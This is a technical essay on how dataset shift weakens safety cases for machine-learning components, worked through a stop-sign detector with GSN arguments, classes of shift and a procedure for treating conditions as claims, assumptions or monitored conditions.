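# Dataset Shift in Safety Arguments for Machine Learning

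## Safety arguments for machine-learning components and why changed data weakens them

Dataset shift occurs when the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs differs between the data used to develop and test a machine-learning model and the data the model encounters in use. Machine-learning researchers mostly treat it as a cause of lost accuracy, but it also weakens safety arguments. Before a train or a medical device may operate, its makers often have to argue in writing that it is safe enough, and for a machine-learning component that argument relies heavily on test results. If a camera component finds nearly every stop sign in a test set, that is a good reason to expect the same on the road only while the images there resemble the test images.

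### The safety case and its notation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. This definition closely follows one by the UK Ministry of Defence, which Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues quote in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. In the UK, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case before certification and approval, according to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins in *Safety Cases*. Standards and regulations for medical devices and air-traffic control also require one, according to Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

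Many authors draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Researchers at the University of York devised GSN in the early 1990s, and the SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) now defines it (SCSC stands for Safety-Critical Systems Club, a community interest company in England). Five of its elements matter most for dataset shift:

- A goal (a rectangle) holds a claim, which is a true-or-false statement that other claims or evidence must support.
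- A strategy (a parallelogram) describes the reasoning that leads from a goal to the goals beneath it.
- A context gives the information that a reader needs to interpret a goal or a strategy, such as the list of hazards behind the phrase "all hazards".
- An assumption (an oval with the letter A) is a statement that the authors take as true and deliberately leave without support.
- A solution (a circle) points to an item of evidence, such as a fault tree or a test report.

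Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues give a small example that uses all five. The top goal is that the system is acceptably safe to operate, and the strategy is to argue over each hazard in turn. The strategy's context is a hazard list, and its assumption is that the list is complete and correct. Beneath the strategy are two goals, one that hazard 1 is mitigated and one that hazard 2 is. Evidence supports the first goal directly. The second goal has another strategy beneath it, an argument over diverse evidence, which leads to two narrower claims.

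If there is a third hazard that nobody listed, both hazard goals can be true and backed by excellent evidence while the top goal is false. The diagram shows a reviewer which assumption to question, but SCSC is explicit that GSN only documents an argument and cannot establish its truth. Hawkins and colleagues point out that most safety arguments are inductive, so even where every assumption holds and the lower claims are probably true, the upper one is probably true but not guaranteed.

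Practice also falls short of the method. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and safety cases written only as paperwork among the weaknesses of current work. All three are especially dangerous when an argument depends on something nobody measured, because authors who set out to confirm that a system is safe have little reason to look for it.

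### Assurance deficits and the operational design domain

An assurance deficit is a known gap in the knowledge or evidence behind a safety argument that lowers confidence in it. Hawkins and colleagues list several ways in which software tests can leave such a gap. The test cases may miss part of the safety requirement, the rule that decides whether an output is correct may be faulty, or the testers may have accidentally tested a different version of the software. They describe a deficit as a blind spot. For example, if nobody has tested a camera component in snow, the result of that test could either support or refute the safety claim.

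Developers cannot remove every deficit, because nobody has complete knowledge of a system and its surroundings. *3.2.2 Managing assurance deficits*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, offers four responses: change the design or the requirements, restrict how the system operates, gather the missing information, or accept the risk. In the snow example, the makers could forbid using the component in snow until they have enough winter data.

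Such a restriction belongs to the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. For a road vehicle, these may cover road types, countries, weather, light and speed. In a GSN diagram, the ODD usually appears as a context of the top goal, so that the goal reads "safe within these conditions". Paterson and colleagues do this in AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), their six-stage method for building the safety case of a machine-learning component. They also warn that engineers can work out the right behaviour for a system only where the ODD description is complete. A complete description is very hard to write for an open road, and how to assure completeness is still being researched.

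### A component that recognises stop signs

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, work through a simplified numerical example. A vehicle must stop at every intersection that has a stop sign. One of its components decides whether a camera image shows such a sign. The component's ODD, which Kläs and colleagues call the target application scope, is "public streets in Germany".

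The dangerous error here is a miss, where the component reports no stop sign although one is present. Kläs and colleagues set a target miss probability of at most 0.002 per sign shown, at a confidence level of 0.9999. A miss need not cause a crash, because other parts of the vehicle may still catch the error. False alarms do not count towards this target. Paterson and colleagues, whose worked example is also a stop-sign detector, set a separate limit of 1% of frames for false detections, since a car that brakes for no visible reason may cause a rear-end collision.

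A program returns the same output whenever it receives the same input in the same state, and Kläs and colleagues note that existing safety standards define no probabilistic targets for software for this reason. A trained model's failures can still be given a probability because the next input is uncertain. The model will fail on some images and not on others, nobody has a list of the ones it fails on, and its failure rate depends on how often those images occur in use. A change in the data can therefore change the failure rate even when the model stays the same.

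The target miss rate also depends on the roads where the vehicle will drive. Paterson and colleagues suggest that engineers set it by asking how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, and then considering how many stop signs the vehicle will meet in that distance. On roads with twice as many stop signs, a component with the same miss rate misses twice as many per mile, so a target of 0.002 that was strict enough for one region may be too lax for another.

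For the test, Kläs and colleagues assume 100,000 images with perfect labels that form a representative sample from public streets in Germany. Every image contains a stop sign, because only misses count. If the true miss rate were exactly 0.002, the component would miss 200 signs on average. A result of 199 is too weak to support the claim, since a component somewhat worse than the target could reach it with a little luck. Kläs and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound on the true rate from a binomial confidence interval, and they find that the claim holds if the component misses fewer than 149 signs. At a true rate of 0.002, the number of misses has a standard deviation of about 14, so 148 is more than three and a half standard deviations below 200. A component with that rate would miss 148 or fewer signs by chance less than once in ten thousand tests.

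Kläs and colleagues leave the choice of notation open, but their argument is easy to write in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The goal is that the component misses at most 0.2% of the stop signs shown to it. The context is the operational design domain (ODD), and the solution is the test report showing no more than 148 misses.

### From the test set to the road

The failure rate of a component is the probability that it gives a safety-relevant wrong output on an input drawn from a stated distribution. For a distribution P it is an average:

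failure rate under P = Σ P(x, y) · m(x, y)

The sum runs over all pairs of an input x and its correct output y. P(x, y) is the pair's share of the distribution, and m(x, y) is 1 if the component makes a safety-relevant error on it and 0 otherwise. In the stop-sign example, P covers only images that show a stop sign, and m is 1 for a miss. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to classifiers and call it the "probability of misclassification per random input". They call the distribution of inputs in use the operational profile, a term from older work on software reliability. The condition for acceptable safety in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) likewise weights each input by its probability within the ODD.

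The errors m in the formula are a property of the component and stay fixed as long as nobody retrains or alters it. The weights P depend on the world, and a change in them can change the failure rate even when the component stays the same.

Nobody can compute the sum for the road, because nobody knows P there. Testers count misses in a sample instead, and in that count each image has the same weight. The argument then takes two steps:

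1. From fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 test images to a failure rate of at most 0.002 under P_test, the distribution from which the test images came.
2. From a failure rate of at most 0.002 under P_test to a failure rate of at most 0.002 under P_road, the distribution that the vehicle meets.

Statistical inference justifies the first step if the images are independent draws and the developers did not use them in training. The confidence level of 0.9999 applies only to this step. It limits the risk that the sample happened to contain unusually few failures, and it would be just as high if all the images came from the wrong country. A test set ten times as large would allow a tighter bound on the failure rate under P_test but would not strengthen the second step.

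The second step holds without further argument only if the inputs on the road are the same as those in the test, occur in the same proportions, and have the same correct answers. The two distributions are then identical, and so are the two sums. The two rates could also agree by accident, if harder images in one place balanced easier ones in another, but no reviewer should accept a safety case that relies on this. Kläs and colleagues similarly require that the test inputs represent the target application scope and that the test data reproduce the true relation between inputs and intended outcomes.

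The condition on proportions is the easiest to overlook, because it can fail without anything new appearing. In an invented example, a component misses 0.0008 of the signs it encounters by day and 0.006 of those it encounters at night, and 90% of the test images are daytime images. The failure rate under the test distribution is 0.9 × 0.0008 + 0.1 × 0.006 = 0.00132, which meets the target. An operator then buys the vehicles for deliveries, and 30% of the signs are encountered at night. The failure rate rises to 0.7 × 0.0008 + 0.3 × 0.006 = 0.00236, which is above the target, even though the component performs no worse on any single image and the test report is still accurate.

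If a kind of input is absent from the test, it has zero weight there, and the component's errors on it do not affect the result. In the worked example of Paterson and colleagues, the developers use images from Germany for a vehicle that will drive on UK roads. Before the vehicle has driven at all, they have to remove signs that do not exist in the UK, rely on the target camera being comparable to the one that took the pictures, and add synthetic images of heavy rain because they find too few real ones. The count of misses cannot show whether synthetic rain is close enough to real rain. Other inputs may lie outside the ODD, as when a car from Germany crosses into France.

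The correct answers can also differ between the test and the road, most simply because a label in the test set is wrong. If a labeller and the component both overlook a stop sign, the test counts the component's answer as correct, although it would be a miss on the road. Kläs and colleagues calculate that with one faulty label per thousand images, and assuming the worst case, in which each faulty label hides a real miss, the component is allowed fewer than 64 misses in the test, where the limit had been 149. Correct answers may also change after the test, for instance if a new traffic rule alters what a sign requires of the driver.

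Sometimes the mismatch is deliberate. Paterson and colleagues want the data for a model's final verification to over-represent difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light, and they want testers to collect it adversarially. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the miss rate on such a set does not estimate the miss rate on the road, so the calculation with 149 misses does not apply to it. Dong and colleagues likewise distinguish tests that try to expose as many errors as possible from tests that assess reliability. A safety case can use both, as long as it does not use results from the error-finding tests to support a claim about reliability.

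Even a test set that matches operating conditions well can become less representative over time. Kläs and colleagues consider it unjustifiable, for most real applications, to assume that the context never changes and the component never operates outside its scope. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* lists three ways in which assumptions about the inputs can become invalid over time: the environment changes, someone adapts the system to a different task, or field experience reveals conditions that nobody had considered. In the last case, the environment may not have changed at all, but the effect on the safety case is the same because the engineers have learned that their assumptions were wrong from the start.

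Kläs and colleagues conclude that the safety case has to state the conditions on the data as claims with their own evidence, because biased collection and labelling errors can violate them in practice. Other treatments are possible, but leaving a condition out is a poor one, since the argument still depends on it and a reviewer has no explicit claim to challenge. The safety case therefore needs a statement for each way in which data on the road can differ from the test data, whether in the inputs, their proportions or their correct answers. What each statement can truthfully claim depends on which part of the distribution has changed and which part can still be assumed fixed, and the usual classes of dataset shift follow that division.

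## The classes of dataset shift and what each one holds fixed

The term dataset shift goes back to a 2009 book, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues found six other names for the idea, including "changing environments" and "fracture points", and proposed definitions that much later work builds on.

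In this literature, "test" often means the stage at which the deployed model receives new data, which a safety engineer would call operation. Below, "test" and P_road have the same meanings as in the previous section.

### Two ways to split the joint distribution

The joint distribution of inputs x and correct outputs y splits into two factors, and there are two ways to do it:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) · P(x) = P(x|y) · P(y)

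In the stop-sign example, x is a camera image and y records whether the scene contains a stop sign. P(x) is how often each image occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability that a given image comes from a scene with a sign. That probability is close to 0 or 1 for a sharp daylight image, but can be anywhere in between for a dark, blurred one. In the other split, P(y) is the share of images with a sign, and, for images with a sign, P(x|y) is how often each one occurs.

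Both equations are always true, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. Moreno-Torres and colleagues choose between them based on the direction of causation. In credit card fraud, they say, the customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so inputs cause labels and P(y|x) · P(x) is the natural split. In medical diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so labels cause inputs and P(x|y) · P(y) is the natural split.

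The causal direction matters because a change in the world often affects one factor of the causal split but not the other. Amos Storkey, who wrote the opening chapter of the 2009 volume, gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but not the risk for a person with given habits. When an outbreak makes a disease ten times as common, the disease still causes the same cough, but a cough is now much stronger evidence of the disease, so a model that learned P(disease|cough) before the outbreak is wrong. Storkey warns that such a model's good performance before a change does not show that it will stay valid afterward.

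For stop signs, the causal direction depends on what y means. If y records whether there is a stop sign at the roadside, the label causes the input, because the sign causes the pixels in the image. If y is the answer an annotator gives after looking at the image, the input causes the label. Until engineers define y, they cannot determine the causal direction or which factor they can expect to stay fixed.

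### Three classes of shift

Moreno-Torres and colleagues define the classes by which factor changes:

- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable.) Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then operates at night.
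- **Prior-probability shift**, also called label shift: P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. A vehicle moves to a town with more stop signs, and the signs and their surroundings look as they did before.
- **Concept shift:** the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes. Where inputs cause labels, P(y|x) changes and P(x) stays the same, as when a new traffic rule alters what an unchanged street scene requires of the driver. Where labels cause inputs, P(x|y) changes and P(y) stays the same, as when an authority replaces every stop sign with one of a new design.

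Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term covariate shift only where inputs cause labels, and prior-probability shift only where labels cause inputs. Later papers often drop this restriction. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) both define the two shifts by their equations alone.

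Each definition specifies what changes and what is held fixed. The class is named for the change, but the invariance matters more. González and colleagues point out that some conditions must stay the same between the old data and the new, or nobody could learn anything about the new data from the old. Likewise, in a safety argument, test evidence from before a shift can support a claim about the road after it only through whatever the shift left unchanged.

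### Which evidence remains valid

The failure rate from the previous section, Σ P(x, y) · m(x, y), shows what carries over. Under covariate shift, it splits into a part that changes and a part that does not:

failure rate on the road = Σ P_road(x) · e(x), where e(x) = Σ P(y|x) · m(x, y)

The first sum runs over inputs, and e(x) is the probability that the component's output on input x is wrong. Neither P(y|x) nor the component has changed, so e(x) is the same on the road as in the test. The engineers need new weights for the sum but can reuse the test results on individual inputs.

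Under prior-probability shift, the natural grouping is by class:

failure rate on the road = Σ P_road(y) · r(y), where r(y) = Σ P(x|y) · m(x, y)

Here r(y) is the error rate within class y, and it does not change under the shift. The miss-rate target of Kläs and colleagues is a limit on this kind of rate. If the vehicle moves to a town where stop signs are more common but look the same as before, the measured miss rate per sign still holds.

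Under concept shift, neither e(x) nor r(y) carries over in general. If P(x) has stayed the same, the test images still represent the road, and engineers can reuse both the images and the component's recorded outputs on them. They only need to label the images again. If only P(y) has stayed the same, they still know how often stop signs occur, but they need new images.

| Class | What changes | What stays the same | Evidence that remains valid |
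|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), how often each input occurs | P(y given x) | The error probability on each input that the test covered |
| Prior-probability shift | P(y), how often each class occurs | P(x given y) | The error rate within each class, such as the miss rate on stop signs |
| Concept shift where inputs cause labels | P(y given x) | P(x) | The test inputs and the component's outputs on them, but not the labels |
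| Concept shift where labels cause inputs | P(x given y) | P(y) | The class proportions, but no error rates |
| Both factors change | Both factors of the causal split | Nothing in general | None without a further assumption |

The last column holds only where the old data provide evidence. Tasche assumes throughout that every combination of input and label that can occur in the new data could also have occurred in the old. If the testers took no pictures at night, the equation for covariate shift may still hold for night images, but the testers have no measured e(x) to carry over.

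The calculation in the delivery example from the previous section also relies on more than covariate shift provides. The vehicles met more of their signs at night, and the new miss rate followed from the old rates for day and night. This looks like covariate shift, since the mix of images changed. But covariate shift keeps the error probability e(x) fixed for each image x, and "night" covers many kinds of image. If the deliveries run mostly on unlit lanes and the night tests took place on lit streets, the night miss rate of 0.006 is wrong for the deliveries, although every e(x) is unchanged. The calculation is valid only if the night images keep the same distribution.

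Under this stronger assumption, which Storkey calls mixture component shift, the data come from several sources, each source keeps its own joint distribution, and only the proportions of the sources change. It is one of three forms of what he calls source component shift, which he thinks may be the most common form of dataset shift. One of his examples is a product made in several factories, where a retailer's supply chain determines how much comes from each. In the delivery example, the sources are day and night, and the miss rate within each source remains valid evidence.

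### When both factors change

Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention the case in which both factors change, but only for completeness. They write that it is rarer than the others and so hard that they "currently consider [it] impossible to solve".

Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), however, find no reason to believe that these cases are rare. In *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, they count them as further forms of concept shift. In their example, every data point of two classes moves the same distance in the same direction, while the class proportions stay the same. Something similar would happen if all of a camera's images became brighter. The shift changes P(x), and it also changes P(y|x) because a value that used to be typical of one class is now typical of the other.

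Where labels cause inputs, the same example is also ordinary concept shift, because P(y) is constant and P(x|y) has changed. Whether a change belongs to the supposedly rare group can therefore depend on how the engineers chose to factor the joint distribution.

Neither paper supports its view with a count of real cases. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give no figures to show that such shifts are rare, and a constructed example shows that they are easy to produce, not that they are frequent. The disagreement is reason enough not to assume by default in a safety case that only one factor changes. Souza and colleagues suggest that when data arrive continuously and the change is gradual, it may be possible to follow it step by step.

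### The same names for different things

The names still vary despite the 2012 effort to unify them, and this affects which evidence an engineer believes to be valid. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that most authors defined covariate shift with P(y|x) fixed, while one paper defined it as a change in P(y|x), which is the opposite. Their own paper formally defines prior-probability shift with P(x|y) fixed, as does the literature they review, but the list in its conclusion mistakenly has P(y|x) instead. An engineer who copied the definition from the conclusion would treat the wrong test results as still valid.

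González and colleagues list seven other names for prior-probability shift, including "target shift", "global drift" and "class-prior change". "Concept drift" is more confusing because it has a wide and a narrow meaning. According to Souza and colleagues, data-stream researchers commonly use it for any change in the distribution, and some call a change in P(x) alone "virtual drift". A supplier could therefore sell a "concept drift detector" that only compares incoming images with old ones and so cannot find a concept shift that leaves P(x) unchanged.

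Hodge and colleagues, who write for safety engineers, define label shift in the usual way, as a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. But they illustrate it with a plot in which a third class appears beside two old ones and the boundary between classes moves. They also group label shift with concept shift as "semantic shifts", which they describe as a gap in knowledge.

Prior-probability shift requires P(x|y) to be the same before and after the shift. A new class was absent from the old data, so it has no earlier P(x|y) to compare and no error rate to carry over. González and colleagues give the opposite example, in which a model is trained to read the handwritten digits 0 to 9 and is then given only 0s and 1s. Those two classes look as they did before, so their old error rates still apply. An argument from prior-probability shift that works when classes disappear therefore gives no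 support when a new one appears.

The type of shift also depends on the set of labels. If the only labels are "stop sign" and "no stop sign", a newly introduced warning sign belongs to "no stop sign". It changes what images of that class look like, so P(x|y) changes and the shift is not a prior-probability shift.

Authors also classify a changed sensor differently. Hodge and colleagues treat a camera fault that blurs the images as a cause of covariate shift, and González and colleagues treat partial sensor damage the same way. Storkey would call a changed sensor domain shift. He imagines an underlying scene that the model never sees and a map from that scene to the recorded input. The fault changes the map but not the relation between the scene and the label. The relation between the recorded image and the label can still change, for instance when blur makes a stop sign and a round red sign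 look alike. The e(x) from tests with the old camera is then no longer valid, but an engineer who classified the fault as covariate shift would still rely on it.

A safety case can avoid most of this if its authors write out the invariance instead of relying on the name. "Stop signs are more common here than in the test, but images with and without them look as they did in the test" is harder to misunderstand than "label shift".

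### Two explanations for the same data

Even with agreed definitions, one change can fit two of them. González and colleagues describe two classes whose inputs never overlap, so each input determines its class. If one class becomes more common, the change is prior-probability shift, because P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. It is also covariate shift, because P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. To separate the two, González and colleagues require that P(x|y) also change in covariate shift.

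This overlap is harmless for safety because both invariances hold and both kinds of evidence remain valid. Sharp daylight images of stop signs come close to this case. Problems arise when inputs could belong to either class, because the two definitions then usually exclude each other and the data may not show which one applies.

For example, suppose x = 1 means that an image contains a large red patch, and a crude component reports a stop sign exactly when x = 1. In the test, half of the images show a stop sign. The patch is present in 80% of the images with a sign and 20% of those without one, so x = 1 in half of all test images. On the road, the vehicle records x = 1 in 62% of images, none of which are labelled.

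Suppose this is prior-probability shift. The patch still appears in 80% of images with a sign and 20% of the others, and the share p of images with a sign has to satisfy

0.8 · p + 0.2 · (1 − p) = 0.62

which gives p = 0.7. On this explanation, 70% of the road images show a stop sign.

Suppose instead that it is covariate shift. Now P(y|x) is fixed. In the test, 80% of the images with a patch showed a sign, and so did 20% of the images without one. The share of images with a sign on the road is therefore

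0.8 · 0.62 + 0.2 · 0.38 = 0.572

or 57.2%. Both explanations fit the recorded 62% exactly. They differ in what they imply for safety:

| Per 1,000 images | Test | Road, if prior-probability shift | Road, if covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component reports a sign | 500 | 620 | 620 |
| Images with a stop sign | 500 | 700 | 572 |
| Missed signs | 100 | 140 | 76 |
| False alarms | 100 | 60 | 124 |
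| All errors | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Per thousand images, the vehicle misses 40% more signs than in the test under prior-probability shift and 24% fewer under covariate shift. The overall error rate is 20% in all three columns, so a team that tracked only accuracy would see no reason to investigate, even if it had labels. An engineer who assumed covariate shift when prior-probability shift had occurred would expect 76 missed signs and get 140.

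More unlabelled images would not help, because they would only make the 62% figure more precise. Tasche states more generally that prior-probability shift cannot be distinguished from covariate shift using only unlabelled new data. Without some assumption about what stays the same, the share of signs on the road could be anything from 0 to 100%.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out prior-probability shift. If the vehicle recorded x = 1 in 90% of images, that shift would be impossible, since even a road where every image shows a sign would produce only 80%. Covariate shift allows any change in P(x) among the inputs that the test covered, so an engineer who checks the inputs and finds nothing against it has learned very little.

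Factorizable joint shift, which Tasche examines, is a broader assumption that includes covariate shift and prior-probability shift as special cases, so adopting it avoids the choice between them. It requires only that the ratio of new to old probability be the product of a factor that depends only on x and a factor that depends only on y. Because it is weaker, it is more likely to be true, but it carries less of the old evidence over. Tasche finds that, without further constraints, it is unsuitable for estimating the share of each class from unlabelled data because it does not determine a single answer.

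### The name of the class needs support

Labelled images from the road can show which of the two explanations is right. In the example, the informative images are those without a red patch. About 37% of them show a stop sign under a prior-probability shift, compared with 20% under a covariate shift, so a hundred labelled images of this kind would usually be enough to tell the two apart. Storkey argues more generally that even a few labelled cases from the place of use provide a great deal of information about the shift, and that deploying a model without checking it there would in most cases be negligent.

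How the test data were collected is another source of support. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat biased selection as a cause of shift and classify it by what the selection depended on. If testers chose images by something visible in them, for instance by driving only in good weather, the result can be covariate shift. If they chose by label alone, for instance by keeping every image with a sign and few of the others, the result can be prior-probability shift. If the choice depended on both, any class of shift can result. Kläs and colleagues deliberately selected their test set by label, so every image in it shows a stop sign. This doesn't distort the estimated miss rate as long as the images are representative of images with stop signs on the road.

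Records of data collection cover only the test side, however, and engineers also have to know what changed in operation. In the night deliveries example, the change in light alters how signs look, so P(x|y) changes, which rules out prior-probability shift. Covariate shift fits only if P(y|x) stays the same. If the deliveries also go to residential streets with more stop signs, a dark, unclear shape at a junction is more likely to be a stop sign than it was in the test, so P(y|x) has changed for the images on which the component is most likely to fail. An engineer who writes "covariate shift" in the safety case is claiming that P(y|x) is unchanged for those images, and that claim needs support like any other in the argument.

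## How a possible shift becomes a claim, an assumption or a monitored condition

Once engineers have written down what they expect to stay the same, they have to decide whether the safety argument will treat that statement as a claim, an assumption or a monitored condition. A monitored condition is a statement that the argument relies on and that the system or its operator checks during operation, with a threshold and a planned response if the check fails.

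### The safety contract

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd describe the assurance of a model as showing that it fulfils a safety contract. For every input that meets a set of assumptions A, the model's output has to meet a set of guarantees G. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes this as

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

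I is the set of all inputs, M(i) is the model's output on input i, and the arrow means "implies". For the stop-sign component, A(i) could mean that an approved camera took image i on a public street in Germany and that the scene contains a stop sign. G would then mean that the component reports the sign.

No trained model of any complexity keeps such a contract on every input, so both papers replace it with a probabilistic condition:

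Σ P_ODD(i) over inputs that meet A and G, divided by Σ P_ODD(i) over inputs that meet A, must be at least AC

P_ODD(i) is the probability of input i within the ODD. AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest tolerable probability that the model's guarantees hold. In the example by Kläs and colleagues, the target miss rate is 0.002, so AC is 0.998.

Engineers can only estimate the failure rate in operation from a test sample. Burton and Herd call the unknown difference between this estimate and the actual rate the "assurance gap".

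Dataset shift can widen that gap in several ways, and the formula shows where each of them acts:

- An input outside the ODD fails A and drops out of both sums. The condition can therefore hold while the component fails on every such input.
- Covariate shift and prior-probability shift change P_ODD. They need not violate A, because A(i) is a condition on one input at a time and proportions are not a property of a single input. When the delivery vehicles in the earlier example met more signs at night, every night image was still inside the ODD.
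- Concept shift changes G if the correct output for an unchanged image changes, as it does under a new traffic rule. A new sign design looks different in the formula, because it gives weight in P_ODD to images that had none before.

The formula has no term for P(y|x). G compares an output with an input, which assumes that the image alone determines the correct answer. An image of a dark, blurred shape does not determine whether the shape is a stop sign. The contract therefore does not capture a change in how often such shapes are stop signs, unless the engineers define G by what is actually at the roadside.

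Burton notes that further arguments have to show that the assumptions are valid and stay valid during operation, but his paper leaves those arguments out. Making them is most of the work in arguing that a system is safe under dataset shift.

### Where shift enters two published arguments

Burton and Herd turn the contract into an argument in GSN. Their top goal, G1, is the contract itself. Its contexts state the function and its safety requirements, such as locating hazardous objects to within 20 cm, and how often the system may miss that tolerance. Assumption A1 covers the operating environment, including the types and distribution of the objects to be found. Assumption A2 covers the surrounding system, such as the quality of the sensor readings. The strategy is to show that the developers have found the causes of poor performance and have reduced or mitigated them, and five goals support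 it:

- G2: the safety requirements are complete and consistent, which depends on a well-defined input domain.
- G3: the data are sufficient. G3.1 concerns the selection of the data and G3.2 the accuracy of the labels.
- G4: the design can meet the requirements, with the help of measures such as out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the development data.
- G5: tests and formal verification show that the trained model performs as required.
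- G6: the developers and operators deal with problems that emerge in operation, through technical measures (G6.1) and procedures (G6.2).

Assumption A1 is wider than condition A(i) in the contract because A1 includes a distribution of objects. That distribution is close to what machine-learning researchers write as P(y), so a prior-probability shift would break A1 directly. A covariate shift already present at release falls under G3.1, where Burton and Herd ask whether the data come from a different region than where the system will operate. Wrong labels fall under G3.2.

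Only G6 covers changes after release. G6.1 requires technical measures that detect effects such as "distributional shift". Burton and Herd cite Moreno-Torres and colleagues for the term but do not adopt their classes of shift. A team could therefore support G6.1 with a detector that only compares images and would miss a new traffic rule, and the diagram would still show evidence beneath the goal. If each invariance had its own goal, the diagram would show that one of them had no support.

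The other argument comes from Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues' (2021) *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, which provides a pattern for each of its six stages. Each pattern is a GSN diagram with placeholders for the details of a particular system. The top claim, G1.1, is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. The only assumption at this level, A1.1, is that the system safety process has identified the right requirements for the component.

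A separate pattern covers the test data, with claims about four properties of the data. The last column of the table matches each property to a part of the joint distribution. This matching is not in the guidance.

| Property | Example in the guidance | Part of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | X-ray images must come from the types of machine in use in UK hospitals | P(x) |
| Completeness | A sign recogniser needs images for 16,856 combinations of sign class, time of day, weather and occlusion | P(x), and whether test evidence exists at all |
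| Accuracy | A model for retinal images made 30% fewer errors once specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of majority vote | P(y given x) |
| Balance | A model for kidney failure learned from data in which 93.6% of patients were male | P(y), and the mix of groups within P(x) |

Balance can conflict with the need for representative data. Paterson and colleagues describe an ideally balanced dataset as one with the same number of samples for every class. Stop signs appear in far fewer than half of the images on a real road, so balancing a test set between images with and without them deliberately introduces a prior-probability shift. A safety case that reports only overall accuracy on balanced data gives no accuracy figure for road conditions.

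These four claims concern data that exist before release. The AMLAS deployment pattern covers the period after release with the goal that the requirements remain satisfied in operation (G6.3). Two of the claims beneath it are that the system monitors erroneous behaviour well enough (G6.8) and that it responds acceptably (G6.9). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues also require developers to monitor the key assumptions about the system and its environment throughout operation. In their example, a pedestrian detector is approved only for daylight, so the car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver when the level falls below a set value.

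They call this an assumption, but it is a monitored condition in the sense defined above. The example works because a light sensor can directly check whether the assumption holds. For inputs in general, they suggest statistical checks that the data stay close to the training distribution. Like Burton and Herd, they do not say which class of shift these checks are meant to detect.

### A procedure for choosing

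Neither argument comes with a rule for choosing between the three treatments. The following procedure is a synthesis of their examples and those of Kläs and colleagues:

1. Write the condition as a sentence that could turn out to be false, and state the period for which the argument relies on it. "Public streets in Germany" is a context, while "the test images show German stop signs in the mix that vehicles will meet this year" is a condition.
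2. Ask whether evidence gathered before release can support the sentence for that whole period. If it can, the sentence is a claim.
3. If it cannot, ask whether anyone can observe in use that the sentence has become false, and can do so quickly enough to act. If so, it is a monitored condition. The argument then needs further claims that the check works and that the response is safe, as in G6.8 and G6.9.
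4. If neither is possible, the sentence is an assumption, and the doubt about it is an assurance deficit.

A single condition often splits into two parts, one about the time up to release and one about the time after it. For example, recordings from vehicles already on German roads can support the claim that the test images match those roads today, but they cannot show that the roads, routes or signs will stay the same.

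In the delivery example, the second half can become a monitored condition. If n is the share of signs that the vehicles meet at night, the overall miss rate is 0.0008 + 0.0052 · n, which stays within the target of 0.002 as long as n is below about 23%. The team cannot guarantee before release that n will stay below this limit, because the operator may change the routes. But the vehicles can record when they detect signs, and the operator can combine these records with route data to track n daily. The limit is valid only while the miss rates for day and night stay as they were in the test, so the argument must address that condition separately.

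Whether an observation comes "quickly enough" depends on how much harm can occur in the meantime. Suppose a team labels 1,000 road images of stop signs a month to check the miss rate directly. It expects two misses a month at the target rate of 0.002 and four at twice that rate. One month's count is often too small to tell the two rates apart. After ten months the expected totals are 20 and 40, which are easy to distinguish, but if the rate has doubled, the vehicles have been driving at twice the accepted rate all that time. Labelling can support a monitored condition only if the team labels many more images or the system can tolerate the delay.

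The table applies the procedure to six conditions from the stop-sign example.

| Condition | What would break it | Evidence before release | Observation in use | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test images match the mix of signs on German roads at release | Covariate shift between test and road | Recordings from vehicles on those roads | Not needed for this date | Claim |
| Vehicles meet at most 23% of signs at night | A change in the mix of day and night | Past routes only | Time stamps and route data, within days | Monitored condition |
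| Stop signs per 1,000 miles stay at or below the figure behind the target | Prior-probability shift | Maps, if the area is fixed | Maps of current routes | Claim for a fixed area, otherwise monitored condition |
| The vehicle is in Germany | A trip outside the ODD | None for future trips | Satellite positioning, at once | Monitored condition |
| Stop signs keep their design and legal meaning | Concept shift | None for future years | Official announcements | Monitored condition, checked by a person |
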